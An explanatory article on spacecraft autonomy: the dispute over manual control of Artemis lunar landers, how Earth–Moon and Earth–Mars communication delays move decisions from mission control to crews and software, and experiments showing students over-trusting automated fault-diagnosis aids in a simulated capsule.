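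The Artemis II crew tested manual control near the spent rocket stage and later in deep space. The vehicle was working, the crew expected to take over, and controllers were watching. These tests are good evidence that astronauts can fly Orion with its controls and displays, but much weaker evidence that they could take over suddenly from malfunctioning software, which is when manual control matters most.

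### The dispute over Starship's lunar lander

In 2021, NASA chose SpaceX to build a lander for its Artemis astronauts, a version of the company's Starship rocket. NASA added a second company, Blue Origin, in 2023. In a report on both contracts published on 10 March 2026 (IG-26-004), NASA's inspector general, its independent auditor, said that NASA and SpaceX disagreed on whether Starship met "the intent" of the manual control requirement.

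Both sides appear to accept that the requirement applies, so the wording suggests a dispute about what it means. The written rule settles the extreme cases but leaves room for argument about designs in between. A screen on which astronauts picked a landing spot and left software to fly there would not comply, whereas a hand controller that could command any path the vehicle can fly would, if it handled well and came with adequate displays.

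The disagreement was getting more serious. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) quotes the inspector general's finding that NASA's own tracking of the risk showed "a worsening trend". The risk was worsening even though NASA staff had worked with the lander companies on manual control design, according to New Space Economy's summary of the audit.

The inspector general was especially concerned about the critical design review, at which engineers settle the detailed design before building the final vehicle. If the two sides had not agreed on a solution by then, the review might "lock in automation as the only available landing method". Changing the design later would delay the schedule. The inspector general thought this pressure made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver, or formal permission not to meet the requirement.

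Propellant shows why manual control is hard to add late. A pilot who wants to inspect the ground before landing has to hover, and on the Moon each second of hovering uses as much propellant as a change in speed of 1.62 metres per second. Hovering for 30 seconds therefore costs about 49 metres per second. For an invented lander with a mass of 200 tonnes and an exhaust speed of 3,600 metres per second, the propellant needed is

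$$200\left(1-e^{-49/3600}\right) \approx 2.7 \text{ tonnes}$$

The lander would have to carry that much extra to the Moon, or its designers would have to take it from another reserve. They may also need to add windows, cameras, wiring and controls. Starship's cabin is more than 115 feet (35 metres) above the ground after landing, so a pilot would probably depend on cameras to see the surface directly below.

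The two sides still disagreed in May 2026, according to NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA’s Return to the Moon*. The article describes the requirement as letting the crew override automated systems during descent, but override and manual control are separate requirements in the written rules. For example, a crew might be able to override an automatic landing by canceling it and returning to orbit, but be unable to steer the lander to a better spot.

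### The Crew Dragon waiver and Blue Origin's undecided design

NASA has granted SpaceX a manual control waiver before, for Crew Dragon, the capsule that takes astronauts to the space station. The crew could still steer despite the waiver, and Doug Hurley flew the capsule from a touchscreen in two short tests on the first crewed flight, in May 2020. But Tribou reports that Dragon has made all its dockings with the station automatically.

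The inspector general pointed out that SpaceX had years of experience with the cargo version of Dragon before Dragon carried people. The Starship lander will not have a similar record before its first crewed landing. Docking also allows more time than landing. A Dragon with a navigation problem can usually stop at a hold point or back away while the crew and controllers discuss what to do. A lander close to the surface has to land or climb away before its propellant runs out. Dragon's successful dockings are therefore strong evidence for automated docking, but they do not make the waiver a good precedent for landing on the Moon.

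The inspector general recommended that NASA review the Dragon waiver for lessons that might apply to the landers, and NASA agreed. The review might identify tests that would justify relying on automation, or show that the waiver depended on conditions a lander cannot meet.

Blue Origin had not yet made the key decisions about manual control for its lander, Blue Moon. Tribou reports that almost half of the changes requested at a 2024 design review were still unfinished, and that the company's critical design review had slipped to the summer of 2026. Because the design was not final, Blue Origin could still include manual control cheaply, but it had less time to test whatever it chose.

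China appears to have made this decision earlier for its own lander, Lanyue. Moon Monday reports that Chinese astronauts have trained in a simulator with manual controls that can override the automatic touchdown, and that their comments have helped engineers improve the lander.

### The case for manual control

NASA's standard calls the crew's ability to control the flight path "a fundamental element of crew survival". According to The Space Review, the inspector general similarly warned that astronauts aboard the landers might be unable to intervene when something went wrong if they had too little manual control, which could lead to the loss of the mission or their lives.

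The landing site strengthens this argument. Artemis crews will land near the Moon's south pole, where some slopes reach 20 degrees and some rocks are 65 feet (20 metres) across. NASA limits a lander's tilt after touchdown to 8 degrees. A map may miss a smaller but still dangerous boulder, and a sensor may misread the ground in long shadows. A person might notice the problem in time. Two uncrewed Intuitive Machines landers have already tipped over near the pole, although a pilot might not have kept them upright.

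Risk estimates alone cannot settle whether a crewed spacecraft needs manual control. According to New Space Economy, Starship met NASA's threshold for lunar operations. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* gives that threshold as a 1-in-40 chance of losing the crew. But according to NASA's standard, such calculations rest on assumptions and cannot alone prove a system safe. Manual control is partly a protection against failures that the calculation left out.

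### The case for relying on automation

SpaceX vice president Jessica Jensen defended the company's lander by saying that its design drew on "years of proven experience from our NASA crew and cargo missions", as quoted in Starlust's *Moon landers for Artemis III*. She also cited the Falcon 9 rocket, which was flying once every two and a half days. She was speaking about the lander in general and did not address manual control.

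Falcon 9 may be the best evidence for SpaceX's approach, because its boosters land upright under engine power with no pilot. The company flies about 146 times a year, which gives it far more practice than any astronaut could get at landing on the Moon. However, the boosters land on flat, prepared surfaces and can use satellite navigation, so their record does not show how well software would choose a safe spot among rocks near the lunar pole.

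The most direct argument for automation comes from Yuri Semenov, chief designer of the Soviet space shuttle Buran, which made its only orbital flight in November 1988 with nobody on board. Two cosmonauts, Igor Volk and Alexei Leonov, had wanted to fly it by hand and complained about the designers to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Semenov replied, in an interview recalled in Rambler's *У NASA и SpaceX возникли разногласия по управлению лунным модулем*, that manual control had always been a backup on Soviet spacecraft and that people should intervene only when the automation cannot cope.

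Buran landed 3 metres from the runway's centre line in gusts of up to 20 metres per second. On the way down, it made a turn that surprised people watching from the ground, but the software had selected a better path. A pilot on board might have mistaken the turn for a fault and taken over from software that was working correctly. One good landing is little evidence of reliability, but it illustrates a drawback of manual control.

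That cost can be set against the benefit. Let $p$ be the chance that the automation would crash and $r$ the chance that the crew would then save the landing. Let $q$ be the chance that the crew take over from software that would have landed safely, and $c$ the chance that they crash after doing so. Manual control reduces the overall chance of a crash by

$$pr - qc$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the automation would fail in five of every 1,000 landings and the crew would save three of those five by taking over. They also take over needlessly in 50 landings and crash in one of them. Manual control then prevents three crashes and causes one. If the crew took over needlessly in 200 landings and crashed at the same rate, manual control would cause four crashes and still prevent three, so the crew would be safer without it.

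This calculation makes the disagreement narrower than it first appears. Semenov wanted manual control as a backup, and NASA's rule does not require crews to use it on every flight. The backup's value depends on whether astronauts can recognise a real failure and fly well after taking over, and both depend on displays and training. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2025 that delays to Starship could leave crews without enough time or facilities to train on its controls. A manual mode that the crew had barely practised would satisfy NASA's rule but might cause more crashes than it prevented.

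NASA has the stronger case for the first few flights because nobody knows much about automated landings with crews at the lunar pole. Software that has never landed this vehicle on that terrain may fail in ways nobody has predicted, which makes $p$ larger and less certain. A long record of successful landings would weaken NASA's case, as it did for docking.

### After August 2026

Turner (2026) reported in *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin* that SpaceX's critical design review had moved to August 2026. Turner argued that NASA's contract type lets the agency follow progress well but gives it limited power to resolve technical disputes over human rating.

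No public account of the review's outcome appears to have emerged by early December, so it is unclear whether the review took place on time or settled the dispute. On 23 October, NASA announced revised plans for both landers without mentioning manual control or the August review. It had updated both contracts earlier in the year and changed its requirements to fit a faster schedule, but it did not say in the announcement whether the manual control requirement had changed.

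SpaceX will carry out two demonstrations of its crew cabin, and Blue Origin will run more tests with people operating its systems. If NASA includes failures in these tests, they could show whether astronauts can understand the displays and take over in time.

NASA has not yet chosen which of the two landers will make the first crewed landing, planned for 2028, and must certify the one it chooses before astronauts use it. Under the rules in Bayt, the head of NASA's exploration directorate would have to endorse any waiver of the manual control requirement. The agency's chief engineer, chief medical officer and head of safety would also have to agree, as would the director of the Johnson Space Center.

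## How communication delay moves decisions from the ground to the vehicle

Astronauts have usually been able to consult mission control before acting on a fault, except during aborts and the last minutes of a landing. Nobody has flown far enough from Earth for a reply to take more than about three seconds. A crew at Mars could wait 45 minutes for an answer and might lose contact with Earth for a few weeks of their stay.

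### Delay and outage

A radio signal travels at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the one-way light time is the distance divided by that speed.

| Place | One-way light time | Question and answer | Typical outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | About 0.001 seconds directly, or 0.25 seconds through a relay satellite | Half a second or less | Gaps in relay coverage, and minutes during re-entry |
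| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | Tens of minutes behind the Moon |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes | About an hour on each low orbit, and two to three weeks at solar conjunction |

Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* gives a slightly higher range for Mars, roughly 4 to 24 minutes. *Mars Communications Disruption and Delay* (Chappell, Chai and Rucker, 2023) explains that the pattern of delays and outages depends on the mission's trajectory, so conditions would change for a crew during the mission.

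A delay makes every message late by a known amount, but controllers still receive all the data and can advise on problems that develop slowly. In an outage, they can do neither. The NASA paper *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* calculates the two separately, using distance for delay and how close together the Sun and Earth appear from the spacecraft for disruption. Relay satellites, such as those the European Space Agency plans for the Moon, can shorten outages but can't reduce the time a signal takes to travel between Earth and the spacecraft.

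Solar conjunction causes the longest outages. About every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and hot gas from its outer atmosphere interferes with radio signals. According to JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Lies Low With Sun Between Earth and Red Planet*, NASA stopped sending commands to most of its Mars missions from 2 to 16 October 2021. Some spacecraft still transmit data to Earth during conjunction, but engineers withhold commands because a spacecraft might act on a corrupted one, as JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction and Why Does It Matter* (2019) explains.

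A fault can start before a communication outage and last through it. NASA was trying to regain contact with MAVEN, a spacecraft orbiting Mars, when solar conjunction interrupted the effort. The agency resumed trying in January 2026, as Mars emerged from behind the Sun (NASA, 2026).

### Artemis II behind the Moon

At 6:44 p.m. Eastern time on 6 April 2026, Orion passed behind the Moon and lost contact with Earth. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6* records that contact resumed at about 7:24 p.m. During the outage, the crew made their closest approach to the Moon, about 6,500 kilometres above its surface, and two minutes later reached their greatest distance from Earth, about 407,000 kilometres.

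At that distance, the one-way light time is 1.36 seconds, a delay controllers would barely have noticed. For 40 minutes, however, no signal got through.

During the communication outage, the crew photographed and described the far side of the Moon. Orion was coasting, and NASA had predicted the outage to within a minute, so the vehicle needed no decisions from Earth. The flyby provides little evidence of how the crew and software would have handled a serious fault by themselves. Apollo crews had the harder task of firing their engine behind the Moon to enter lunar orbit. Controllers checked the spacecraft and gave permission for the burn before contact ended, then waited for the spacecraft to reappear to learn whether it had worked.

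Four days after the flyby, Artemis II lost contact again when plasma (electrically charged gas) surrounded the capsule during re-entry. A capsule cannot pause re-entry to wait for the link to return. Outages can also come without warning. Starlust's *Artemis II* (2026) reports a brief one about 51 minutes after launch, which did not affect the crew or the mission.

### The time budget

Controllers can decide how to respond to a fault only if the data can reach Earth and a command can return before the harm occurs. With $\tau$ for the one-way light time and $T$ for the time to effect, the condition is

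$$t_{\text{detect}} + 2\tau + t_{\text{analyse}} + t_{\text{execute}} < T$$

This is the best case, in which the first batch of data contains everything the controllers need. Asking the crew to check a seal and report back adds another two light times. An outage adds the time remaining until contact returns.

The crew's budget has no light times, but it contains steps that a staffed control room can skip:

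$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{wake}} + t_{\text{locate}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{execute}} < T$$

Mission control has people awake at all hours, each watching one part of the vehicle. A crew of four may all be asleep, and may not include an expert on the part that failed. Software only has to detect the fault, apply its rules and carry out the response.

### Three holes in a cabin wall

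A leak shows how these budgets divide decisions among the three. Suppose a 100-cubic-metre cabin starts at sea-level pressure, 101 kilopascals (kPa), and the leak has to be isolated before the pressure falls to 70 kPa. People can still think and move at 70 kPa, which is about the air pressure at an altitude of 3,000 metres, so the limit leaves some margin.

Because there is a vacuum outside, the air leaves the hole at the speed of sound. Engineers call this choked flow, and its rate depends only on conditions inside the cabin. If the air stays at 20 °C, the pressure $p$ falls according to

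$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{C_d A k}{V}\,p, \qquad k=\sqrt{\gamma R\theta}\left(\frac{2}{\gamma+1}\right)^{\frac{\gamma+1}{2(\gamma-1)}}\approx 199 \text{ m/s}$$

where $V$ is the cabin's volume, $A$ the area of the hole, $\theta$ the absolute temperature, $R$ the gas constant for air and $\gamma = 1.4$ its ratio of specific heats. The discharge coefficient $C_d$ allows for the shape of the hole, and is 1 for a hole that does not obstruct the flow. The time for the pressure to fall from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is then

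$$t = \frac{V}{C_d A k}\ln\frac{p_0}{p_1}$$

This gives about 1,840 seconds, or 31 minutes, for a hole of 1 square centimetre, and a tenth of that time for a hole with ten times the area.

The three budgets can be compared in a scenario where the one-way light time is 12 minutes and the crew are asleep. Detection takes 30 seconds and closing a powered hatch takes 1 minute, whoever orders it. Controllers need 15 minutes to analyse the data. The crew need 2 minutes to wake, 6 to locate the leak and 5 to understand the situation. Software needs 10 seconds to decide.

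| Hole | Time to reach 70 kPa | Ground needs 40.5 minutes | Crew need 14.5 minutes | Software needs 1 minute 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm² (3.6 mm across) | About 5 hours | In time | In time | In time |
| 1 cm² (11 mm across) | About 31 minutes | Too late | In time | In time |
| 10 cm² (36 mm across) | About 3 minutes | Too late | Too late | In time |

Ground controllers can still make the decision for the smallest hole, but the crew have to make it for the middle one, and software has to make it for the largest.

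Distance from Earth changes the result only for the middle hole. Near the Moon, controllers would need about 16.5 minutes and could comfortably make the decision. They could no longer do so once the one-way light time exceeded about 7 minutes, which would happen partway through many journeys to Mars. Software has to handle the largest hole even in low orbit.

The leak times are approximate. Air flows less freely through a ragged hole, and with a discharge coefficient of 0.6, every time in the table would be two-thirds longer. A fast leak also cools the air. If the cabin walls had no time to warm it, the largest hole would bring the pressure down to the limit in about two and a quarter minutes instead of three. Software would still finish with about half a minute to spare. The smallest hole lowers the pressure by only 0.12 kPa in the first minute, so sensors might take much longer than 30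 seconds to detect the leak, but five hours is more than enough time to allow for that delay.

The assumed response times are less certain. A crew woken by the alarm would have to decide what to do about the middle hole while still impaired by sleep inertia. This is one reason to let software close an empty module's hatch while the crew sleeps, as in the earlier table of permissions for a leaking module.

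An outage can move a decision to the vehicle even when the delay alone would have left it with the ground. If the middle hole opened just as the vehicle went behind the Moon, the pressure would reach 70 kPa before a 40-minute outage ended. Only a hole smaller than about 0.1 square millimetres, a third of a millimetre across, would leave enough time to wait out a three-week conjunction.

Designers can also return a decision to controllers on Earth by lengthening the time to effect. The middle hole loses about 1.4 kilograms of air per minute at full pressure. A reserve of 100 kilograms, fed in as fast as the air escapes, would hold the pressure for 70 minutes and give controllers about 101 minutes in total, though the crew might reasonably prefer to close the hatch at once and keep the air.

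### Who takes over from Earth

Delay by itself gives more authority to the crew but not to the software. A crew that is awake and has the right information and an hour to think can make any decision that controllers could have made. Giving the decision to software requires another reason, such as little time before a problem takes effect, too much work for the crew, or no one on board.

Workload also limits how much the crew can take over from the ground. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Gateway, a space station NASA planned to put near the Moon, would have a crew of four instead of the six or more on the International Space Station. A crew that small could not take over everything that people on the ground do, even if they were able to do each task.

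NASA has tried to reduce workload while leaving the decision with a person. On the International Space Station, Frank and his colleagues automated the startup and shutdown of a rack of scientific experiments. After one action by an operator, the software sent 59 commands and monitored 236 items of data, work that normally occupied three flight controllers. Astronauts later ran the software from on board. Somebody still has to start the procedure, so heavy workload is a weaker reason than a three-minute leak for letting software act without approval.

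### Authority granted in advance

If controllers cannot approve an action when it is needed, they can approve it beforehand. JPL does this at every solar conjunction by sending its Mars spacecraft a list of simple commands to carry out over the next few weeks.

A list of commands works if nothing unexpected happens. To allow for surprises, controllers can instead grant a limited permission. Eurasia Review recommends that such a permission specify where the vehicle may go, which kinds of action it may take, which reserves it must not touch and which decisions still need fresh approval. For a two-week outage, a permission to manage batteries might read:

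- The software may move power from the main battery to a failing one whenever the failing one drops below 40 per cent charge.
- It may do this three times, after which it must leave the failing battery switched off.
- It must keep the emergency battery above 80 per cent.
- The permission ends when contact returns, or after 16 days if that comes first.

The limit on repeats keeps the software from acting again and again on a false reading, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. The permission needs an expiry date because controllers based it on the vehicle's condition before the outage, and that information becomes less reliable with time.

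Time limits are a poor safeguard for software permissions that keep the crew alive. If the software's permission to close a leaking module's hatch expired during a long solar conjunction, the crew's survival would depend on a renewal that Earth could not send. Such permissions should end only when conditions on board change, for example when somebody enters the module.

A veto by controllers is harder to arrange than advance approval. The veto window must exceed the round-trip light time plus the time for analysis, or 39 minutes under the assumptions used for the leak. As with a veto by the crew, the software should treat silence as consent only if it has confirmed that its proposal arrived and that a reply could have come back. During an outage, it needs earlier permission or a decision by the crew.

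Permissions can also be too narrow. A spacecraft might miss a brief geological event because nobody had allowed it to point its instruments there, according to Eurasia Review. For science, controllers can let the spacecraft choose from a wide range of harmless actions. Since 2022, NASA's Perseverance rover has autonomously selected rocks to study, using criteria its science team set.

### Commands that arrive too late

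A command that was correct when controllers on Earth sent it can be wrong by the time it reaches the vehicle. If signals take 12 minutes each way and controllers spend 15 minutes on analysis, the vehicle receives a command based on data that are 39 minutes old.

Suppose controllers see that module A is losing air and send a command to open a valve that feeds in more from a reserve tank. Before the command arrives, the crew leave module A and seal the hatch. Opening the valve would now empty the reserve into space through the leak. If the controllers had attached a condition that the valve may open only while the hatch is open, the vehicle could reject the command and report the reason.

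An expiry time on the message would not have prevented this mistake. The Bundle Protocol, a standard for sending data over slow and interrupted links, lets a network discard messages that are too old, but the valve command might arrive within its permitted lifetime and still be wrong. Only a check against the vehicle's current state can establish whether the command still makes sense.

NASA can make such checks with PLEXIL, a language it developed with Carnegie Mellon University that lets engineers attach conditions to each step of a plan. According to Frank, the program that runs the plan always gives the same result for the same sequence of inputs, which makes its behaviour easier to test.

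Designers also have to decide what happens if a condition fails halfway through a sequence. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018) considers changes to a spacecraft's electronics, such as switching on the equipment for a docking. While the ground is in contact, the vehicle can hold in an acceptable intermediate state and wait for instructions. In a long outage, it should begin a change only if it can return to the old state or find another way to reach the new one. Returning to the old state suits a slow operation that can be repeated later, but a docking or engine burn that cannot be delayed needs another way to reach the new state.

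### Diagnosis on board

A crew can use the authority they gain from communication delay only if they have the information that controllers use. On the International Space Station, nearly all analysis of sensor data takes place on the ground. Badger and colleagues explain that when an electronics box fails, controllers collect its logs and look for the cause, then switch the box off and on again. If that does not work, they ask the crew to replace it. A crew at Mars would need the logs, the tools for reading them and a spare box.

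NASA has tested software that could do part of this work. The Advanced Caution and Warning System compares a vehicle's data with a model of how its parts fail and how each failure affects the rest. Engineers ran it on a laptop, using data from Orion's first, uncrewed test flight in 2014 mixed with simulated faults. It covered about 3,500 kinds of failure and checked about 2,500 data items once a second. Flight controllers thought it would help them understand failures quickly, though they would need training and practice.

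In another test, space station crews managed a water-quality analyser and a set of laptops 22 times in seven months without the usual help from Earth. They used software that monitored the equipment, planned the work and diagnosed faults. Frank reports that the crew and software together managed the analyser correctly 88 per cent of the time. This is encouraging for equipment that can wait for a second attempt, but the same failure rate would be far too high for an emergency such as a cabin leak. The test did not include a fault that threatened anyone.

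A model of known failures also cannot identify a failure that its engineers left out. Zaccarine (2024), in *Characterizing Self-Sufficiency and Habitability for Autonomous Deep-Space Habitat Operations*, notes that fault management is difficult to automate even in current spaceflight, where experts on the ground are readily available. She suggests several ways to prepare crews for unforeseen faults, including equipment designed from the start for the crew to repair. Repairable equipment may be the most dependable option, because a crew who can open and inspect a pump need less help from the diagnostic software.

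### When contact returns

The end of an outage has dangers of its own. The vehicle may have used propellant, switched to spare equipment or changed course, while commands based on its old state wait in a queue on Earth. The two sides should compare records before acting on any of them:

1. The vehicle keeps control and holds any queued commands.
2. It sends its present configuration and a list of what it did during the outage.
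3. Controllers compare this list with their own records and withdraw any commands that no longer apply.
4. They renew, change or cancel the permissions that the software used.
5. Normal commanding resumes.

Eurasia Review recommends that the record of each action include the rule the software applied, the sensor readings, the software version and the supplies available at the time. Controllers can then tell whether the software applied a bad rule or applied a good rule to bad data. After a long outage, the full record may be too large to send quickly. For the power system, Badger and colleagues suggest that software take detailed snapshots of significant events and send the most important ones first.

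At Mars, comparing the ground's record of the vehicle's configuration with the actual one takes at least one signal round trip, and the configuration may change again in the meantime. Designers could borrow a method from shared databases and give each configuration a number. Controllers would attach the last number they had received to every command. If the vehicle had since moved from configuration 41 to 42, it would hold any command written for 41 and send an update. This prevents conflicts even when controllers have outdated information, but the number should change only for important differences, or the vehicle would hold nearly every command.

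### NASA's autonomous-from-Earth requirement

Bayt requires that a deep-space vehicle be able, without communicating with Earth, to perform every function whose loss would be catastrophic. This requirement also applies to emergencies and aborts. Each programme determines how many of these cases to cover, with the goal of covering them all. On the way to the Moon and in lunar orbit, the crew must be able to abandon the mission and return home without Earth-based systems. During a descent to the surface, they must be able to abort and meet the spacecraft that will take them back.

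Controllers on Earth keep a role because the requirement for remote control still applies, although Bayt does not require uninterrupted radio coverage. They may therefore be the best people to handle a fault, provided that the crew would survive a loss of the link.

The requirement has an exception for slow hazards that arise while the crew have a return vehicle available. In the leak example, a programme could use the exception for the smallest hole, because the crew would have about five hours to consult controllers, board a docked capsule and depart. It could not do so for the largest hole in the same cabin, so the exception applies to individual hazards rather than to whole modules or vehicles.

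The rule sensibly does not define "long" in hours, because the threshold depends on how quickly the crew can board and leave. But the programme has to treat the presence of a working return vehicle as a condition of the operating envelope. If the capsule develops a fault or leaves for another task, a decision that controllers could safely make before may have to move to the crew within hours.

The exception would be of little use at Mars, because a crew there could leave for home only when the planets were suitably placed, and their return vehicle would then have to keep them alive for months.

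### Gateway's 21 days without Earth or crew

Gateway was to have been the first large test of a crewed vehicle that could operate on its own. Crews would have lived aboard for only a few months of the year. According to Frank, NASA required Gateway to operate for up to 21 days without communication from the ground while uncrewed.

The Moon's position would not have caused a communication outage this long. The length matches the longest conjunction outage that Badger and colleagues assumed for Mars, and they described the planned station as a place to demonstrate technology for deeper missions. The plan they cite would have limited communication with the empty station to eight hours a week, even though much more was possible.

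NASA built a prototype of the software that such a station would need, called a vehicle system manager. Engineers tested it in eight scenarios, with and without faults, in which it ran a simulated habitat through a 55-minute eclipse on battery power alone. The software monitored 208 measurements and could respond to 159 faults. It drew up a new plan every five minutes, or sooner if something failed. The test showed that planning, diagnosis and execution could work together, but 55 minutes is a small fraction of 21 days, and slow problems such as leaks, corrosion or drifting sensors would hardly have had time to appear.

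No such station will test the requirement soon. On 24 March 2026, NASA announced that it intended to pause Gateway "in its current form" and concentrate on a base on the lunar surface. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, avoided calling the station cancelled and said the agency could return to it, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan* (2026).

In April, NASA ordered work to stop on HALO, one of the Gateway station's living modules, which had corrosion throughout its main structure. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) quotes an estimate by NASA's inspector general that Gateway would not have operated before 2032. In August, NASA and the module's builder said they would reuse its technology in three demonstrations on the lunar surface, covering power, temperature control, communications and autonomy.

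Those demonstrations could develop some of the same software, but equipment on the surface does not have to keep an empty cabin fit for people to return to. Vehicles that can wait unattended are still needed. Isaacman announced new contracts in November and said that returning astronauts would find the first parts of the base already in place (NASA).

### A spacecraft waiting in Mars orbit

Badger and colleagues provide the most detailed study of a crewed vehicle while its crew is away. They consider a mission of about 500 days at Mars, during which the ship that brought the crew waits in orbit while they work on the surface. The ship has to survive a solar conjunction of two to three weeks without help from Earth. It also spends about an hour of each two-hour orbit behind the planet, out of contact.

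The team compared how much each system now depends on people with how much the mission would allow. They used their own version of time to criticality, which is the time from the first sign of a problem until it critically affects operations if no human responds.

| System | Time between expected commands, now | Needed at Mars | Time to criticality, now | Needed at Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin pressure | Minutes | Weeks to months | Minutes to hours | Hours |
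| Attitude control | Hours to days | Months | Seconds to minutes | Hours |
| Power distribution | Months | Months to years | Milliseconds | Hours to years |
| Communications | Months | Months | Minutes to hours | Days |

Power distribution already runs for months without commands, but a short circuit can do damage within milliseconds. Badger and colleagues propose that software detect abnormal currents early, switch off less important equipment and connect other batteries. If the software can stop the damage within milliseconds, it does not have to complete the repair, because people then have hours or longer to choose what to do next. Like a reserve of air, this gives people time to make decisions that software would otherwise have to make.

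An empty cabin also makes some faults less urgent. Nobody needs breathable air, so the team expected the oxygen supply to be off, which reduces the danger of fire. The pressure might also be lower to save gas. But equipment inside may still need pressure and warmth, and water left in the pipes must not freeze. An empty vehicle also lacks astronauts, who now take many samples and find many leaks. The team recommended studying whether robots that carry sensors around the cabin would be cheaper than fixed sensors everywhere.

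During conjunction, only the astronauts on the surface would be able to command the ship. The team assumed that the astronauts would have all the controls and data that controllers on Earth have, but would use them only in an emergency. They could reach the ship only when it passed overhead or through a relay, so every system had to be able to go several hours without their commands. NASA's exception for slow hazards could not relax this requirement, because the ship is the crew's return vehicle.

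## Experiments on crews who supervise automation or lose prompt help from the ground

Astronauts far from Earth will have to supervise software with less help from mission control. Psychologists have studied this kind of supervision mostly in students working at a simulated life-support console. NASA has studied the loss of prompt help by delaying messages between crews and controllers, both in a mock habitat and on the space station.

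### A simulated cabin that breaks down

For *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students in Berlin to look after the air in a simulated space capsule. The simulation regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself until a part fails, such as a valve that leaks or sticks. An alarm then comes on, and the operator has to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator or the software has to keep the affected system stable. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and confirm a radio link about twice a minute.

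One group worked without help throughout, and the other three each had a software aid. The aids all gave the same diagnosis but did different amounts of the remaining work.

| Aid | What the software did | What it left to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | Named the fault | Choosing and carrying out the response |
| Diagnosis and advice | Named the fault and listed the necessary actions | Carrying out the response |
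| Diagnosis and action | Named the fault and, once the student approved, carried out the response | Approval |

The last of these aids works at level 3 in NASA's "act" column.

Each student worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. The aided groups worked without the aid in the first and last blocks and used it in the middle three. At the end of the fourth block an extra fault occurred, and the aid named the wrong cause. The students had been told that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check every diagnosis before ordering a repair.

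While the aids were right, the groups that had them diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the group without an aid. Students whose aid also carried out the response did best. They ordered repairs after about 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds for the other two aided groups, and kept oxygen within its limits for longer.

Every aid gave its diagnosis at the same moment, so earlier diagnoses don't explain the faster repairs. Manzey and colleagues concluded that students with the most capable aid accepted its diagnosis sooner and checked less when checking was laborious. To confirm the most complex faults, students had to operate part of the system and watch what happened. Those who no longer operated anything by hand during repairs tended to skip this step.

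Without the aid in the last block, all three groups of students could still diagnose faults, and did so faster than at the start. Two groups had also become better at keeping the oxygen stable by hand. The third group's aid had done this for them, so it was the one skill they had stopped practising. They did slightly worse at it than in the first block, though the effect was weak.

### When the diagnosis was wrong

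Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted its wrong diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly.

How much the software did after making a diagnosis had no clear effect on whether students followed a wrong one. Six of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid only named the fault, seven when it also gave advice, and five when it carried out the response. Groups this small could hide a moderate difference. Still, the result is a warning to designers who hope to make a function safer by leaving the last step to the crew. If the software names the wrong valve, having an astronaut close it by hand gives no protection unless the astronaut also questions the diagnosis.

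The simulation hid each reading until the student clicked on it, so Manzey and colleagues could see which readings each student had opened. Seven of the 18 had skipped at least one reading they needed. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error had spent longer on each reading than usual, while those who missed it had spent no more time than they did when the aid was right.

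These students on average opened 93.5 per cent of the readings they needed while the aid was reliable, but many had stopped taking in what they saw, which is a different failure from habitually approving prompts without checking them. A log showing that an astronaut opened the right displays before approving an action is therefore weak evidence that the approval was informed. A prompt could ask the astronaut to enter the reading instead of just viewing it, though the experiment did not test this.

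The aid was still worth having. Suppose it is wrong about one fault in 50, people accept its mistakes as often as these students did, and those who catch a mistake go on to find the right cause. The share of faults that end in a wrong repair is then

$$0.02 \times \frac{18}{42} \approx 0.9\%$$

The students without an aid chose the wrong repair for about 9 per cent of faults. On these assumptions, the aid would have to be wrong about one fault in five before people did better without it. But the comparison counts every wrong repair equally, so an aid that fails mainly on rare and dangerous faults could do more harm than its average error rate suggests.

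Professional training does not remove the problem. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the motion of the aircraft contradicted the advice. Pilots' performance suffered more when the aid recommended a wrong action than when it only reported the wrong location.

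### Letting the aid fail in practice

A second experiment in the same paper tested a remedy. All 88 participants, again engineering students, used the aid that acted after approval. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. The table shows how many students accepted that last diagnosis.

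| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The aid had never been wrong | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| The aid had been wrong once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Altogether, nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Everyone had received the same warning that the aid could be wrong, so seeing it fail once made students less likely to accept the wrong diagnosis than the warning alone did.

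Students who saw an early failure trusted the aid less, and Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the loss. These students kept checking even as their trust recovered, opening 97 per cent of the readings they needed, against 92 per cent for the others.

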